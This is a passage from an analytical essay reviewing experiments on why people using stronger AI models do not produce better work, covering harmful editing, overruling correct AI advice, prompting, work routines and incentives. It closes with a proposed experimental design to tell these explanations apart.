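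This looks like Merali's explanation on a smaller scale, but part of it may be regression to the mean. After almost any change, passages with unusually high scores tend to score lower and those with unusually low scores tend to score higher. Language models that edited the abstracts also improved weak ones and made strong ones worse, so the pattern isn't specific to people.

Editing looks more effective in the human reviewers' decisions. Hazra and colleagues found that careful stylistic edits improved an AI abstract's chance of acceptance when the editor knew that AI had written it. After editing, reviewers' decisions didn't depend on whether AI or a human had written the original abstract.

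The damage in these abstracts also seems too slight to turn a 6 into a 4.3. A loss that large probably requires a different recommendation or a missing piece of analysis rather than a few clumsier sentences. Among editors with at least a master's degree, those who knew an abstract was AI-written replaced more words and phrases and restructured less, with the share of restructuring about 16 percentage points lower. If Merali's professionals did the same, they would have left the main argument of a good draft alone.

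People also seem to edit less when there is less to fix. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 novices wrote audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening in a video. They worked from scratch, from a basic AI draft and from a draft that followed professional guidelines. The better drafts saved them time and effort, while they deleted more of the worse ones and rewrote them heavily.

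The novices also stuck to the draft's wording and sometimes missed subtle errors. Sticking to the wording leaves the errors in a flawed draft, but it should also protect an excellent draft from harmful edits. So harmful editing probably happens, but I doubt it explains most of the gap in Merali's experiment.

### Overruling a better answer

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is famous for showing that good AI makes people lazy, but its results fit the opposite problem at least as well. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each read 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills.

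Some recruiters worked alone. Others got recommendations from an algorithm and knew roughly how accurate it was. These simple prediction algorithms predate the current chatbots. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
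| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75%-accurate AI, which supports the idea that people pay less attention when a tool is better. But the amount of information they clicked on wasn't clearly lower, and the one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the better AI did worse, with borderline statistical significance, only on a measure that also counted how confident they were (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

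Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters given the AI that was 85% accurate would have done better by accepting every recommendation without review. They made the correct decision only 74% of the time because they overruled some of its correct recommendations.

If the AI was right on exactly 85 of every 100 applications, the figures in the table imply that recruiters overruled about 18 correct recommendations and fixed about 8 wrong ones. They caught roughly half of the AI's mistakes, but they were wrong most of the time when they disagreed with it. Recruiters rejected about 15% of recommendations even from the perfect AI, which the instructions described as right more than 99% of the time.

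Collins also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate. The instructions gave them different numbers and also described them in different words, such as "a few mistakes" for one and "some mistakes" for the other, so nobody can tell whether people reacted to the numbers or the words.

Other studies have found the same reluctance to rely on a stronger AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. It also cites the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people and AI working together performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when the AI was better, and 0.46 better when the person was.

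This suggests that participants in Merali's office tasks may have read a better memo than their own and still preferred their own conclusion. But the recruiters had only a recommendation to accept or reject, while a memo includes the reasoning behind its conclusion. That reasoning could make a good answer easier to recognise, or give the reader more to disagree with.

### Asking for too little

A strong model can't give a good answer if the user leaves out relevant information, as members of the public often did when describing their symptoms in the medical experiment. It is harder to measure how much prompting matters when the model improves, because the prompts usually improve at the same time.

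Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate them in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, participants made at least ten attempts to recreate a picture with an image generator. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top 20%. The analysis covers 1,893 people, each randomly assigned DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts. Participants did not know which version they had.

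People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target by 0.19 standard deviations on an automatic measure of similarity. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The researchers then ran everyone's DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3:

- The old prompts produced better images on the new model, which accounted for 51% of the total gain.
- Prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3 did better still, which accounted for the rest.
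- Those newer prompts made no clear difference on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

The even split is uncertain. The p-value of 0.024 for the part attributed to prompting implies an interval from about 0.001 to 0.015 on the similarity scale, and the total gain was 0.016. Prompting could therefore account for very little of the gain or nearly all of it.

GPT-4's hidden rewriting of users' prompts removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, because it often added details or changed what the user had meant. So software between the user and a better model can waste the model's ability, just as users can.

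If the central estimate applied to office work, people who never changed their prompts would still get about half the benefit of a better model, so their grades would rise, but more slowly. Poor prompting could keep grades completely flat only if people asked for work that a stronger model couldn't do any better, such as correcting the spelling of a memo they had written themselves.

Jahani and colleagues also wrote down a simple model of the user's choice, which supports the argument against effort as the sole cause. In it, quality is

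Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the AI's ability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort spent on prompts. Each unit of effort costs k. A user who weighs quality against effort ends up with

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

so a better AI always leads to better results, even if the user makes less effort. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, raising θ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best amount of effort from 3.2 to 2.3, but quality still goes up from 0.8 to 0.9. (The paper states that effort rises as the AI improves. In this formula that happens only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k.)

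The picture task was unusually easy to learn from, since people could see the target and tell at once how close they were. Someone writing a memo gets no such feedback. But Merali's participants already had written instructions they could paste in, so prompting well took very little skill.

*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), a later experiment, varied the size of the model in an assistant that looks up documents before answering. People did better with an 8-billion-parameter model than with a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one brought no clear further gain (p = 0.35). At every size, people using the assistant did better than the assistant alone. Results can therefore level off, or appear to, even when people are improving on the model's output.

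### Imposing a way of working

If people use a model badly when left to themselves, a good routine might help. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested such a routine at the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot assistant. All 388 employees in the trial had Copilot, so the trial compared two ways of using the same tool.

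The employees worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

| | Worked as they liked | Followed the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that handed in a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
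| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |

The routine seems to have made the plans worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An AI judge graded the plans and gave higher scores to longer ones. Adjusting for length cuts the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Tiredness could also have contributed, because the pairs with a routine worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gap alone.

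Many pairs couldn't follow the routine because they had trouble connecting. Among pairs that reported how they had worked, the 22 that followed it averaged 12.5, compared with 17.2 for those that worked as they liked. That comparison isn't randomized, but it suggests that technical trouble wasn't the whole problem. Copilot had to write from a short conversation, which probably contained much less than the two people knew.

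The routine lowered scores by 0.81 standard deviations, while access to AI raised them by 0.34 in Merali's office experiment. The experiments used different tasks and graders, so the sizes of these effects can't be compared closely. Still, the way people work with a model can clearly matter a lot, and a routine that seems plausible can easily produce worse results than no routine.

Later that day the employees did a writing task alone. Beforehand, those who had followed the routine got training in treating AI as a "thought partner", while the others learned about Copilot's features. In the thought-partner group, 77% of the documents got full marks, compared with 62% in the other group. This is weak evidence that the training worked, because the researchers chose this measure only after seeing that most documents had the maximum score, average scores didn't clearly differ, and more than half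 of the thought-partner group handed in nothing.

### Pay, and who judges the work

Merali's bonus rewarded high grades, so participants had a reason to keep a good draft. In the experiment reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants offered more for originality kept less AI text than those offered more for technical quality. Their writing was more varied but somewhat lower in technical quality. Few people in the experiment accepted the AI's draft unchanged.

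Who judges the work may also matter. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), 208 people wrote captions for 20 pictures in November 2024. Everyone could earn $1 for each caption in the top 30%. Some knew ChatGPT would choose the winners, and the others knew a person would.

| | Human judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per caption | 229 | 251 |
| Seconds per caption | 94 | 85 |
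| Captions with pasted text | 10% | 20% |
| Grade from human graders, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |

People wrote longer captions in less time when ChatGPT was the judge. The researchers conclude that quality fell, because both kinds of grader gave these captions lower grades than other captions of the same length. Before adjusting for length, the human graders rated the captions written for ChatGPT 0.10 points higher. They gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so the extra 22 characters should have raised grades by about 0.22 points. Whether that counts as worse work depends on whether the client wants longer captions.

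The pasted captions are more relevant to Merali's puzzle. Pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI, but the researchers treat it as the main sign of outside help. Captions without pasted text took almost three times as long and got lower grades from human graders, as we would expect if the people who pasted were handing in good drafts. Yet people pasted half as often when a person was going to judge the work, perhaps because they expected a person to disapprove.

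Merali's participants may have had the same worry. Human experts graded their submissions, and those graded 0 or 1 earned nothing. These grades were typically given because the person had ignored the instructions or there was "evidence of bot usage". That rule may have been aimed only at people who used AI without permission. But if participants with an assigned model thought it applied to them too, they had good reason to protect their pay by rewording an excellent draft or writing their own, and it would be wrong to blame their skill.

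### An experiment that would decide

The experiments so far vary the model, the pay or the starting draft, but a test of the competing explanations needs all three. Researchers could randomly give each participant

- a weak model, whose own answers earn about 3.5, or a strong one, whose answers earn about 6;
- a flat fee, or a fee plus a payment for every grade point; and
- an empty chat window, or a complete draft that the assigned model has already written from the full instructions.

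The researchers should tell participants plainly that they may hand in AI text unchanged. Graders who don't know the source of each text would grade every submission and its matching AI draft. For participants who start with an empty window, the researchers would generate the same kind of draft but not show it to them. The main result would be the submission's grade minus the draft's.

With the strong model, the explanations predict different results.

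| Explanation | Starting from a complete draft | Starting from an empty window | Paying for each grade point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort alone | Same grade as the draft | Same grade as the draft | Grades rise if more work can improve the draft |
| Harmful editing | Below the draft | Below the draft | The loss grows, because people edit more |
| Not recognising better work | Below the draft | Below the draft | Little change |
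| Asking for fragments | Same grade as the draft | Below the draft | The loss shrinks if people take more care over prompts |
| Not using the model, out of habit | Same grade as the draft | Close to unaided work | The loss shrinks if people try the model |
| Not using the model, out of principle | Close to unaided work | Close to unaided work | Little change |

Results with the weak model also help test whether people only want to save effort. If they do, they should leave its drafts at a grade of about 3.5 when they get a flat fee, and improve them when they are paid for each point. If they raise the grade to 4.3 even for a flat fee, they care about quality for its own sake, and saving effort is a poor explanation for what they do with the strong model.

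If grades vary as much as they did in Merali's experiment, about 400 pieces of work would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect from any one of the three changes. Finding out whether one change alters the effect of another by half a point would take about 1,500 pieces, three times the number of accepted tasks in that experiment.

The table still shows similar results for people who make drafts worse by editing and people who can't recognise better work. To tell these problems apart, the researchers could show each participant someone else's submission and the draft it came from, without labels, and pay them for correctly choosing the one with the higher grade. If participants choose well but still spoil their own drafts, the problem is their editing. If they choose no better than chance, a stronger model won't help them until they have another way to tell which version is better.
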